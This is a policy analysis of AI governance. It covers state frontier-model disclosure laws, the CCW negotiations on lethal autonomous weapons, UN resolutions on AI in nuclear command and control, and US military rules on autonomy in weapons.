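Computing thresholds are still useful for deciding which companies need to set up a testing programme. Computing use is easy to measure before a model exists, and the thresholds exempt thousands of small developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller models might need further legislation, and the state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after.

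President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI offers a precedent for a better rule for biology models. It set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. Evo 2 would have exceeded the biology threshold twentyfold. The rule ended when Trump rescinded the order, and neither state law includes anything like it. A revived version should probably depend on the kind of data as well as its quantity, because a model trained on human viruses warrants more scrutiny than one trained on plant genes.

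### Disclosure or approval

Legislators chose disclosure partly because stricter proposals had failed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that state bills put more weight on transparency and less on liability after the controversy over SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in 2025 that banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the March 2026 rewrite dropped the ban. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus around requiring companies to write and publish safety frameworks.

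There is a reasonable case for requiring only disclosure, because nobody yet knows which test result should disqualify a model. If a government had set the limit in early 2025 at an expert's score on virology questions, it would have blocked models that later made no clear difference to novices in a real laboratory. Disclosure lets regulators learn before they set a limit. It can also expose failures, as when Anthropic's risk report disclosed that its biological filters had been inactive.

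But disclosure works only if somebody can act on what it reveals. Officials in California and New York may learn that a model is dangerous but have no power under these laws to stop its release, so long as the company has followed its own framework. The fines are also small. A company with $20 billion in revenue can be fined at most $1 million for a violation in California, compared with $600 million under the EU's 3% rule. The timing of enforcement matters more than the size of the fine, because a fine after a biological attack does nothing for the people it harmed.

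An approval system would have its own problems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a federal check before release is only as strong as the testing agency's capacity. It suggests that, with about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than building an industry of private assessors. That favours the SAFE AI Act's design over the other two. The James Madison Institute fears that a president could use approvals to extract concessions, including over what models may say. The unpublished federal framework makes this worry hard to dismiss, though the worry is a stronger argument for written criteria and court appeals than against approval. American courts would also have to decide how far the First Amendment limits such a system.

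The case for requiring approval is strongest for models whose developers plan to publish the weights, because a regulator's decision about such a model has an effect only before release. For closed models, regulators can reasonably rely on disclosure and a power to intervene, as the EU does. A law could require approval only for open models that reach a defined level of biological capability, but it would not stop a developer in a country without such a law from publishing a similar model.

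California and New York could fix their reporting gap with much less argument by requiring developers to tell the state in confidence, within days, when a test puts a model above the developer's own biological threshold. Developers already run these tests, and officials would learn of the danger in time to ask what the developer planned to do.

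## The talks on autonomous weapons

The AI laws of Europe, California and New York regulate developers and do not cover when an army may let a machine choose a target. The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, restricts such choices, although diplomats wrote most of it before such machines existed. Efforts to add to it began in 2013, when members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to discuss lethal autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In November 2026 the convention's 128 members agreed to draft an instrument by 2028 but left open whether it will be legally binding.

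### The law that already applies

The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. The rule of distinction lets forces attack combatants and military objectives, but not civilian property or civilians taking no part in the fighting. Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires the people planning an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, and to call the attack off if it turns out to break either of the other rules.

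These duties fall on people, who must make more of their judgements in advance when they use an autonomous weapon. Suppose a commander sends a drone to search an area for six hours and destroy any air-defence radar it finds. The commander has to assess proportionality before launch, without knowing which radar the drone will hit or when. Striking a radar in an empty field raises no problem, but a crew might park one beside a hospital. The commander can shorten the search, pick an area without civilians or keep a radio link open to stop the attack. Whether these precautions are enough depends largely on how predictably the drone behaves.

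Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons without outside inspection and need not publish the result. A review of a weapon's software can quickly go out of date, because an update may change how the weapon picks its targets.

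The United States, Israel, India and Türkiye never joined the protocol. Customary law still binds them to the three rules on attacks, but it is less clear whether it obliges them to review new weapons. The United States reviews them as a matter of policy.

### Why one state can block a decision

The CCW is a short framework treaty from 1980 with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as landmines and incendiary weapons. In 1995 members added a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had put them into service. That protocol remains the best evidence that the CCW can ban a weapon in advance.

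The CCW's members decide by consensus, like those of the BWC. Any single country can therefore block an agreement without winning the argument, and ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) points out that this pulls every deal towards the minimum that all members will accept. A reluctant country usually does not even have to object, because other delegations remove whatever it dislikes to keep its support.

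A state can also accept a text while recording its own interpretation of it. Before the expert group adopted its report in September, Türkiye stated for the record that the text created no new legal obligations and should not become the basis for a binding treaty, according to a United Nations transcript.

In exchange for this weakness, the CCW keeps the main military powers involved, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. South Africa wants treaty negotiations but has warned against moving them out of the CCW.

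### What the experts agreed in September

In 2023 the members told a group of governmental experts, open to every member, to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging its legal nature. The group met for 30 days over three years, with Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, as chair. Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, thought the group might well fail to agree. On the final day, 4 September 2026, the chair proposed that delegates "stop the clock" and return at 7:30 p.m. They adopted a report by consensus that night.

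The group had gone years without agreeing on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. A draft from December 2025, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), described a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology that can recognise, choose and attack a target without human intervention. The September version is a working description, which later talks may revise. In den Bosch recorded that the group based the definition on what a system can do and declined to make it depend on a weapon's intended purpose or main function. Otherwise, a manufacturer could have escaped the rules by calling an autonomous mode secondary.

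The description excludes attacks on a specific group of targets chosen by the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack. It covers a drone that is ordered to attack tanks in general and selects which ones to hit, but not a missile that guides itself to a particular formation of tanks picked out by an officer.

A good deal of the rest of the text was cut in the final week. The table compares earlier drafts with the adopted version. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) analysed one of those drafts in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The adopted version is shown as delegates described it the following week at a preparatory meeting, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

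| Subject | Drafts of June and July 2026 | Text adopted on 4 September |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires | Use banned | No specific ban |
| Weapons that target people | No ban | No ban |
| Human judgement and control | Required, with detailed practical measures | Required, with fewer measures |
| Predictability, reliability and traceability | Required | Left out |
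| Legal review after a weapon has been modified | Included | Left out |

France still found clear prohibitions in the resulting text, while Brazil called them diluted. As the ICRC told the preparatory meeting, the remaining text is largely a reminder of existing law. In effect, it prohibits autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, which were already unlawful before the talks began.

The regulations apply to all other autonomous weapons. States should reduce risks, including the risk of bias, at each stage of a weapon's life. People must be able to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. States are also to carry out legal reviews, though Türkiye accepted this only in line with its existing obligations. Humans remain responsible for what the weapon does, and no state can transfer accountability to a machine.

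Some of the cuts were about wording. In den Bosch deleted one paragraph, which dealt partly with manufacturing, because several delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked making existing duties look optional. He explained this in a session recorded in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), and left the paragraph for possible future negotiations.

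### What human control means in the text

States agreed that "control and human judgement" are necessary to comply with the law. Italy described this control as direct or indirect, which covers a wide range of arrangements. An operator who watches a video feed, ready to abort, exercises control, and perhaps a commander who set a search area and a time limit hours earlier does too.

Türkiye said it does not read the text as requiring constant direct human control in every phase of use, or as preventing a weapon from navigating and protecting itself within limits that a human has already authorised. Russia agrees that human control matters but wants each state to decide what form it takes. Cuba wanted the text to require "meaningful" control throughout a weapon's life.

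Norway regretted the loss of a more precise safeguard, which would have required a human to authorise any material change to a weapon's mission or targets. Such a rule would have distinguished a commander who sets a weapon's limits from one who only activates it. Without it, two armies could use very different systems and both claim to comply. The American directive on autonomous weapons allows similar variation because it calls for an "appropriate" level of human judgement.

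### The Review Conference in November

The experts' report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Support for a treaty had been growing. Stop Killer Robots (2025), the main campaign for a treaty, counted 42 states ready to negotiate on the draft text in September 2025, and Stop Killer Robots (2026) put the number above 70 by August 2026. Jurist reported that, halfway through the conference, the campaign listed 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. This last count uses a broader criterion than the other two, so some of the increase may be due to the change in criterion.

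Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Either Russia or the United States could have blocked the proposal alone, and reports differ on which did more to stop it. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) names Russia, while a Swiss report quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) singles out the United States among the opponents.

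The conference ended in the early hours of Saturday 21 November, after a night of negotiation. Members gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. They will decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after it has been drafted.

"Elaborate" is a stronger word than the disappointed campaigners suggested. The UN used the same verb when it set up the committee that wrote its 2024 convention on cybercrime. But that committee knew from the start that it was writing a treaty, and its rules allowed a vote. The CCW group has not settled whether it is writing a treaty, and its rules do not allow a vote. A state that dislikes binding rules can therefore object first to the content and later to the legal form.

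The new mandate goes somewhat further than Russia wanted in September, when its delegate said the group should remain a forum for discussion. It is closer to what the United States requested at the same meeting, a mandate of several years with time for more detailed legal and technical work. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the outcome a significant step forward, while Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down". Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who also chairs the talks on biological weapons, said that diplomats are "very slow".

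### Whether existing law is enough

States that oppose new prohibitions have a serious argument. The law of war applies to every weapon, including future ones, and holds commanders responsible whichever weapon they use. Russia says it sees no convincing case for more restrictions and believes autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. That is possible, since a machine does not fire out of fear or revenge, and some sensors distinguish objects better than a tired soldier does. India adds that rules should not stigmatise a developing technology or impede its peaceful use.

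The United States has a more moderate position than Russia. It wants the group to explain in more detail how the existing rules apply to these weapons and when a modified weapon needs a new review. Such an explanation would be useful even without a treaty, because ministries currently answer these questions separately. Austria fears this will lead to "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

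The ICRC, which promotes respect for the law of war, wants new bans on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict well enough and on those designed or used to target people, along with a set of restrictions. The organization finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which a machine could attack people without a serious risk of hitting civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. Whether somebody has surrendered often depends on a gesture and its context. The ICRC also worries that police forces and criminals would acquire such weapons.

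For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC would allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. These stay military however they are being used, but a civilian bus that can become a lawful target while it carries soldiers may be carrying schoolchildren again by the time a machine strikes. Earlier drafts contained this restriction, but it had been removed by July.

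The opponents' case would be stronger if they had been willing to write the existing law down. Additional Protocol I already forbids attacks with weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the protocol requires. The draft's ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons mostly applied that rule to a new technology, but it was dropped in the final week. Brazil complained that the adopted text falls short even of states' existing obligations. Opponents can fairly reply that the draft also required users to anticipate a weapon's effects, which goes a little beyond the protocol's wording, but that is hardly a reason to delete the ban rather than edit it.

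The ban on targeting people, by contrast, would create new law. It would also be harder to verify, since a drone that recognises vehicles may need only new software to recognise people. The ICRC's humanitarian argument for the ban is strong, but armies that expect to face mass infantry attacks are unlikely to accept it soon.

### Negotiating somewhere else

When the CCW failed to ban anti-personnel mines and later cluster munitions, willing states negotiated treaties banning both outside it, in 1997 and 2008. The UN General Assembly offers another route because it can adopt a treaty by vote, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 after three states had blocked consensus. In November 2025, 156 states voted for an Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, though it asked the CCW to finish its work and did not open separate talks.

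Few governments openly want to leave the talks yet. Panama came fairly close in September. It doubted that another round of discussion would be worth the cost, suggested cutting the group's meetings to at most five days a year if the old mandate continued, and raised the possibility of using Article 8 of the CCW. That article lets a majority of members call a conference on a new protocol, but the conference would probably still work by consensus.

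Russia says discussion in other forums would be counterproductive, and India and South Korea warn against parallel sets of rules. Singapore makes this argument best. It shares the hope for binding rules but says a treaty would hardly be effective if the states with significant capabilities stayed out.

Both sides can cite the landmine treaty. The United States, Russia and China never joined, yet the trade in anti-personnel mines largely stopped and many armies destroyed their stocks. But in 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave the treaty because of the threat from Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia would face the same pressure from the start, and drone software is much easier to rebuild in secret than a minefield. Trying the CCW until 2028 is therefore reasonable, as long as the willing states use the time to prepare a text they could take to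 another forum.

### What such a text would do about escalation

Humanitarian law limits how armies fight in order to protect people, but whether a war starts or spreads is mainly a matter for the UN Charter's rules on the use of force. An autonomous boat that sinks a foreign warship far from any civilian could comply with humanitarian law's rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution and still turn a crisis into a war. If the boat fires by mistake in peacetime, it may start an armed conflict, and humanitarian law would then apply to that conflict.

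Some of the proposed restrictions could direct autonomous weapons toward targets that risk nuclear escalation. The ICRC would limit the weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles and military radars, because attacking these is relatively safe for civilians. But some of those missiles may carry nuclear warheads, and some of those radars give warning of nuclear attack. A state that lost either to an autonomous weapon might conclude that a disarming strike had begun. The ICRC's restriction is still a sensible way to protect civilians, but it would need a companion rule that keeps autonomous weapons away from nuclear forces and the systems that support them.

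The text would be most useful for reducing the risk of accidental escalation. Operators who understand what a weapon will do are less likely to be surprised by it, and limits on time and area reduce the chance that it crosses a border. Negotiators cut the provisions on predictability and on changes to the mission, which would have reduced this risk the most. Even careful testing has limits, because two rival systems may react to each other in ways that neither army could test beforehand.

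Schwarz and Dorsey, two academics who support a treaty, argue that binding rules would help keep autonomous warfare from making violence "easier to unleash". This is a fair worry, since a government that risks no pilots may be quicker to attack. Yet the September text does not limit how many autonomous weapons a state may own or where it may station them. Armenia wanted it to address transfers to other countries, but the revised draft did not.

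Rules written to prevent escalation would look more like the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. It required warships to keep their distance, banned mock attacks and gave the two navies a regular way to raise complaints. An equivalent for autonomous weapons could require states to mark areas where the weapons operate and to keep the ability to recall them. The closest proposal in the CCW talks is an American one for voluntary exchanges on how states apply the law to these weapons, which the United States calls a confidence-building measure. India also wants states to share their practices. Neither idea depends on a treaty, so members could start in 2027.

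### Software that only proposes targets

The September description probably leaves out most decision-support systems, which armies already use far more widely than fully autonomous weapons. Software such as Maven does not fire weapons. If an officer approves a building the software suggests and a pilot bombs it, humans have both selected and attacked the target.

The same could be true of a list of 300 buildings that the officer approved at one every twenty seconds. The three rules on attacks would still apply, and the officer might well have broken the duty to verify, but the provisions written for autonomous weapons would not apply. Lawyers also disagree on whether Article 36 requires a state to review software that only gives advice.

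The chair's recorded understanding is open to argument. It excludes groups of targets that personnel "have themselves determined", but an officer who accepts all of the software's suggestions has arguably not determined the targets. If the software also sends approved targets straight to a drone, the software and drone together begin to resemble a functionally integrated weapon. A government that wanted to avoid the rules would argue the opposite, and nobody in the CCW has the authority to overrule it.

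This gap matters more for escalation than for most other purposes, because a commander in a crisis is much more likely to consult a decision-support system than to release a weapon that chooses its own targets. Automation bias can then make the commander's final approval a formality. The expert group could narrow the gap in 2027 by stating that a target counts as a person's own choice only if that person had the time and information to reject it.

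## UN resolutions and political declarations on nuclear and military AI

Armed forces will probably use AI to inform nuclear decisions long before any government lets it fire a nuclear weapon. The CCW talks, which run to 2028, mostly leave out software that only advises. Governments have instead addressed AI in nuclear command through soft law: a General Assembly resolution, pledges by a few leaders and several summit declarations. Some nuclear-armed states have promised human control in their own statements but voted against a text on the subject written by other countries.

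### Where AI could enter nuclear command

A nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system does several jobs before anyone decides whether to launch. For early warning, infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket and radars track it, while software helps crews tell an attack from a space launch or sunlight on clouds. Analysts combine images, intercepted signals and other reports to judge whether a rival is preparing to strike. Planners match weapons to targets and draw up options. Communications networks carry warnings up to the leader and orders down to the forces, possibly through equipment damaged in an attack. AI could sort signals, find patterns, suggest options or reroute messages.

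Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the commander of US nuclear forces as saying in March that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission because they help it interpret huge amounts of data. In October 2024, an earlier commander saw potential to integrate conventional and nuclear capabilities more closely. Neither commander was proposing to let AI order a launch.

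A president who must approve every launch still relies on information from the rest of the system. If a warning system raises one false alarm of a major attack per century, and the real chance of such an attack is one in a thousand each year, then a thousand years would bring about ten false alarms and one real attack. Roughly ten in eleven alarms would be false, even though the system almost never makes a mistake. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises with any event this rare. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to cross between continents, so a leader would have little time to ask how the software produced the warning.

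In November 1979, American warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack because a training scenario had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, saw nothing and called off the alert within minutes. An AI system that merges every sensor into a single assessment could make that check much harder, unless its designers keep the original readings separate and the crews practise using them.

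Errors elsewhere in the chain can matter as much. Planning software that offers only forceful options narrows the leader's choice, and a network that delays an order to stand down could be as dangerous as a false alarm. In *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026), Braulio Fausto, a Mexican diplomat at the UN, also points out that governments would have to keep track of how their own systems behave while trying to read a rival's intentions. A promise of human control therefore means little unless it specifies which of these tasks it covers.

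### What resolution 80/23 asks for

Mexico proposed *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025. In the first of the resolution's four operative paragraphs, the Assembly demands that humans keep control and oversight of NC3 systems, including those that use AI, until nuclear weapons have been eliminated.

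The second paragraph urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that affirm this principle, put it into practice, and state that NC3 systems with AI will not autonomously initiate decisions to use nuclear weapons. States may voluntarily tell other governments how they carry this out, as far as national security allows. The third paragraph calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures (steps such as notifications that make a state's behaviour easier to predict). RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that this work is meant to happen within existing disarmament forums. The fourth paragraph puts the subject on the Assembly's agenda for autumn 2026.

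"Demands" is a strong word for a body that cannot bind its members on this matter. The resolution sets no deadline, appoints nobody to check compliance and does not define human control or oversight. An officer who reads a program's output and can switch the program off arguably has both. Read literally, the demand also covers every automated relay in a communications network, which Mexico is very unlikely to have intended.

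### Why most nuclear-armed states voted no

The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (United Nations, 2025) lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of these have or are believed to have nuclear weapons. The other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, did not vote against the text.

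France, speaking also for Britain and the United States, explained the three countries' votes on several nuclear resolutions that year. Their most likely difficulty with this one is its scope, since it covers whole systems, while their own pledge covers actions critical to a nuclear decision. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, connects the American vote to the Trump administration's wider resistance to international controls on AI. Israel has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons, which would make it hard to publish a policy on how it commands them. Russia's reasons may resemble those it gives in the CCW, where it sees no need for new rules.

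Less hostile governments explained their doubts in more detail in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. According to an automatic transcript, United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Switzerland supported the resolution but regretted that it did not address what human control requires for nuclear weapons in particular, or how the follow-up work should proceed. Switzerland also thought one paragraph mixed ordinary digital risks with AI-specific ones and might overstate how directly an AI error could cause a nuclear incident. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities.

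Mexico had already revised the text to meet objections of this kind. The final preamble mentions that AI might help verify disarmament, and Fausto has acknowledged that AI could identify threats more accurately. Egypt complained that these compromises had made the resolution much less ambitious, and that the nuclear-weapon states "still elected to turn their back". It also objected to calling the risks "possible", since it considers them real.

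Egypt has a point, because softening the text did not win over France, Britain or the United States. But Switzerland's criticism suggests a better tactic than restoring the stronger language. Mexico could copy those three governments' pledge word for word into the next resolution, so that they would have to support it or explain why they opposed their own policy.

### What the nuclear powers have promised themselves

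In a 2022 paper for a review of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), France, Britain and the United States pledged to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" usefully extends the pledge to early warning and analysis. But "critical" weakens it, because each government decides for itself which actions qualify, and "involvement" could mean anything from an independent check of the sensors to a glance at a screen.

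In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This commitment covers only the final decision, so a state could automate all its warning, analysis and planning and still keep it.

| Text | Who made or adopted it | What humans must control |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge of 2022 | France, Britain, United States | Actions critical to informing and executing a nuclear decision |
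| Lima statement, 2024 | United States, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | 118 states, including none of the four above except possibly China | The whole of NC3, including any AI in it |

These are all political commitments, which a new government can drop without breaking any law. None of the four governments appears to have renounced its pledge. The preamble to resolution 80/23 cites the Lima statement for the United States and China, but describes the 2022 wording as the long-standing policy of only France and Britain. Other governments could easily ask whether the Trump administration still accepts the word "informing" in the 2022 wording, and the answer would be useful. American law separately contains a provision on human control of nuclear weapons. Russia does not appear to have made an equivalent public pledge.

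*The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, lists these uneven commitments among the main limits on the resolution, along with great-power rivalry and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

### The treaty reviews of 2026

The NPT lets five states keep nuclear weapons for the time being, while every other member forgoes them. Its members review it about every five years and try to adopt a final document by consensus. In 2026, they failed for the third time in a row, after four weeks of meetings, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*.

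The 2026 NPT Review Conference failed because the United States insisted on a sentence about Iran's nuclear ambitions that Iran refused to accept, according to diplomats cited in Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). AI did not cause the failure, since the drafters had already removed the wording on AI in nuclear command. InDepthNews (2026) reports that only Russia had opposed that wording in earlier drafts.

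If that account is right, France, Britain and the United States were prepared to accept some language on AI months after voting against Mexico's resolution. They would then have objected more to that resolution's text than to its principle. It would also mean that one government's objection to a paragraph was enough to remove it. Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) concludes that the conference failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons.

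In December, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on nuclear-armed countries to keep their nuclear weapons under human control, according to *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026). None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended. Latin American governments, which created the first nuclear-weapon-free zone in a populated region in 1967, want to go further and keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) altogether, according to *Latin America's Long Game* (Anduiza, 2026). Resolution 80/23, by contrast, accepts AI in these systems as long as humans control it.

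### The Assembly's work on military AI in general

On the day it adopted resolution 80/23, the Assembly passed a broader resolution on AI in the military domain by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. Britain and France, which had opposed the nuclear resolution, neither voted against this one nor abstained.

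The United States had voted for a similar resolution in 2024, but its delegation now warned of "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over AI, as Klare reports. The resolution urged states to address the opportunities and challenges of military AI. It also provided for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026, where governments would discuss the Secretary-General's report on the subject, existing and proposed rules, and possible next steps. The UN's disarmament office was to summarise the discussion for the Assembly that autumn.

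Three days of talks cannot centralise control, so the American worry is easier to understand as one about where such talks lead. Work on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) also began with informal meetings, and it now has a mandate to draft an instrument. Boycotting the talks still seems a poor way to prevent a similar outcome, because a government that takes part can at least argue for voluntary measures.

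The General Assembly was due to consider nuclear AI again in autumn 2026. According to Stop Killer Robots, 163 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons, apparently in the same session. Civilian AI was far more divisive. On 25 November the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved a draft on the UN's role in governing non-military AI by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports objections from the United States and the European Union. Resolutions on military AI may therefore win large majorities partly because they commit states to do little.

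### The Political Declaration and the summits

In 2023 the United States issued a Political Declaration on military AI, which individual states can endorse. The first version, from February, repeated the 2022 pledge on nuclear weapons. The final version, from November, left it out, so the declaration now applies to nuclear forces only through its general measures.

Several of the declaration's measures could still help in a crisis. Under the declaration, senior officials should oversee uses with serious consequences. Developers should give each system a well-defined purpose, test it against that purpose throughout its life and document their methods so that auditors can follow them. Forces should be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. Endorsing states met in March 2024 and formed working groups on assurance, accountability and oversight.

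The declaration's endorsers include Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but not China, Russia or India, so it is more useful for aligning allies' practices than for managing a crisis between rivals. The Trump administration does not seem to have withdrawn it, but the United States voted against holding a three-day discussion of military AI, which leaves it poorly placed to recruit new endorsers.

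A separate series of summits on responsible military AI, which the Netherlands and South Korea started, at first reached across the main rivalry.

| Summit | Text | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 of the 85 attending | No | No |

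The texts became more specific as support fell. The Hague text mostly called for further discussion. The Seoul blueprint included the broad nuclear wording from 2022, and China declined to endorse it. Two months later Xi accepted the narrower Lima wording. This suggests that the scope of the wording mattered to Beijing, although it may instead have preferred a deal with Washington to a text drafted by American allies. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine all endorsed the 2026 principles. Russia has endorsed none of the three texts.

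### How a promise without legal force can still work

A declaration can change behaviour if it gives officials something definite to do. The Hague Code of Conduct of 2002 is a good example from outside AI. More than 140 states have subscribed to this non-binding text, promising to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets in advance. Announcing a launch takes little effort, and other countries can detect unannounced launches by satellite.

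Agreeing on shared definitions is the easiest first step for AI. If the United States and China both promise human control, their officers should know whether that means a person approves each warning or supervises a system that issues warnings by itself. Otherwise, either side could act in good faith and still appear to have broken its promise. Militaries can also write a definition into training manuals and purchasing rules, where it may outlast the government that agreed to it.

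Hotlines let leaders check a frightening report with the other side. The United States and the Soviet Union set theirs up in 1963, after messages during the Cuban Missile Crisis had taken hours to arrive. An AI version might need little more than a list of technical contacts and a standard message saying that a particular drone or program has malfunctioned and is not acting on orders.

The best model for notification is a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects, or showed signs of interference, in a way that could risk nuclear war. That agreement is binding, but states could reuse its wording in a political declaration and add serious AI malfunctions to the list of events to report. They would not have to reveal how their systems work.

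Incident reporting requires more of governments. An air force that learns its software mistook an airliner for a bomber could warn others who use similar models, but doing so would expose a weakness. Governments might begin by sharing accounts with allies some months after an incident, with the technical details removed. Rivals could exchange much shorter reports, limited to incidents the other side had probably already noticed.

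### Whether such measures reduce escalation

Nobody has tested an AI-specific measure in a real nuclear crisis, so the evidence comes from older arrangements, and it is mixed. In 1995 Norway told Russia in advance about a scientific rocket, but the notice went to a ministry and did not reach the Russian radar crews. They took the rocket for a possible missile, and President Boris Yeltsin reportedly activated his nuclear briefcase. An agreement on AI would have to ensure that notices reach the people who monitor the warning systems.

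A hotline also works only if governments use it. India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan in March 2022 and did not publicly acknowledge it for two days, although the two armies have a hotline. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. Neither incident escalated, but forces were not on high alert in either case.

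Confidence-building measures do even less against a state that means to attack. In February 2022, Ukraine used the Vienna Document, a non-binding European agreement on military transparency, to ask Russia to explain its military build-up. Russia ignored the request and invaded within days. Such measures therefore mainly protect against accidental and inadvertent escalation.

Hotlines work only when people have time to talk, and AI makes this old weakness worse. If two automated systems react to each other within seconds, a phone call will come too late to prevent the first exchange, though it may prevent a second. States would also need to build in delay, for instance by promising not to raise nuclear alert levels on an AI warning until officers have confirmed it from an independent source. A government that fears losing its missiles on the ground might refuse, so the measure is more realistic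 for countries whose submarines could survive a first strike.

### What outsiders could check

Some promises are easy to verify. Anyone can see whether a government has published a policy on human control. States with satellites can check launch notices, and the parties to a hotline can test it every day.

A promise about what software does inside a command post is far harder to check than a warhead count. Software, unlike a warhead, can be copied or replaced overnight, so a state could show inspectors one version and run another, and even an honest inspection might be out of date after the next update. Inspectors who studied the code might also learn how to attack it.

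The UN is setting up a group of 21 experts on verifying nuclear disarmament, which will meet between January 2027 and September 2029. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the group's suggested topics include warheads, nuclear material, facilities and delivery systems, but not AI or command systems. The list is indicative, so the experts could add them. The United States voted against creating the group because of its cost, so the group is unlikely to get access to American systems.

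Nuclear-armed states could demonstrate their procedures without revealing their software. A state could invite foreign officers to an exercise where the organisers feed a false warning into a training system, and let them see whether the crew checks it against other sensors. The host would choose its best crew, but the visitors would still learn that a procedure exists and roughly how long it takes, and the host would have to train somebody to carry it out.

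Surveys that Payne cites suggest that automated nuclear threats seem more credible. If so, a government that publicly promises human control makes such threats harder for itself to use, even if nobody can verify the promise. A government that refuses to make the promise leaves its rivals uncertain about its reasons.

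## National military rules and contracts with AI suppliers

Promises of human control take effect through the orders that defence ministries give their forces. The United States publishes more of these orders than most military powers, so its orders are the easiest to examine. It also buys much of its AI from private companies, and in 2026 a dispute over one company's contract terms reached two courts.

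### Which weapons need a senior review

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) is the main American directive on autonomous weapons. It dates from 2012 and took its present form in January 2023. It binds the whole department, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, and covers a weapon from design to use in combat.

Officials first have to classify the weapon. Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets that an operator has selected, and autonomous if it selects targets itself. The CCW's working description makes much the same distinction.

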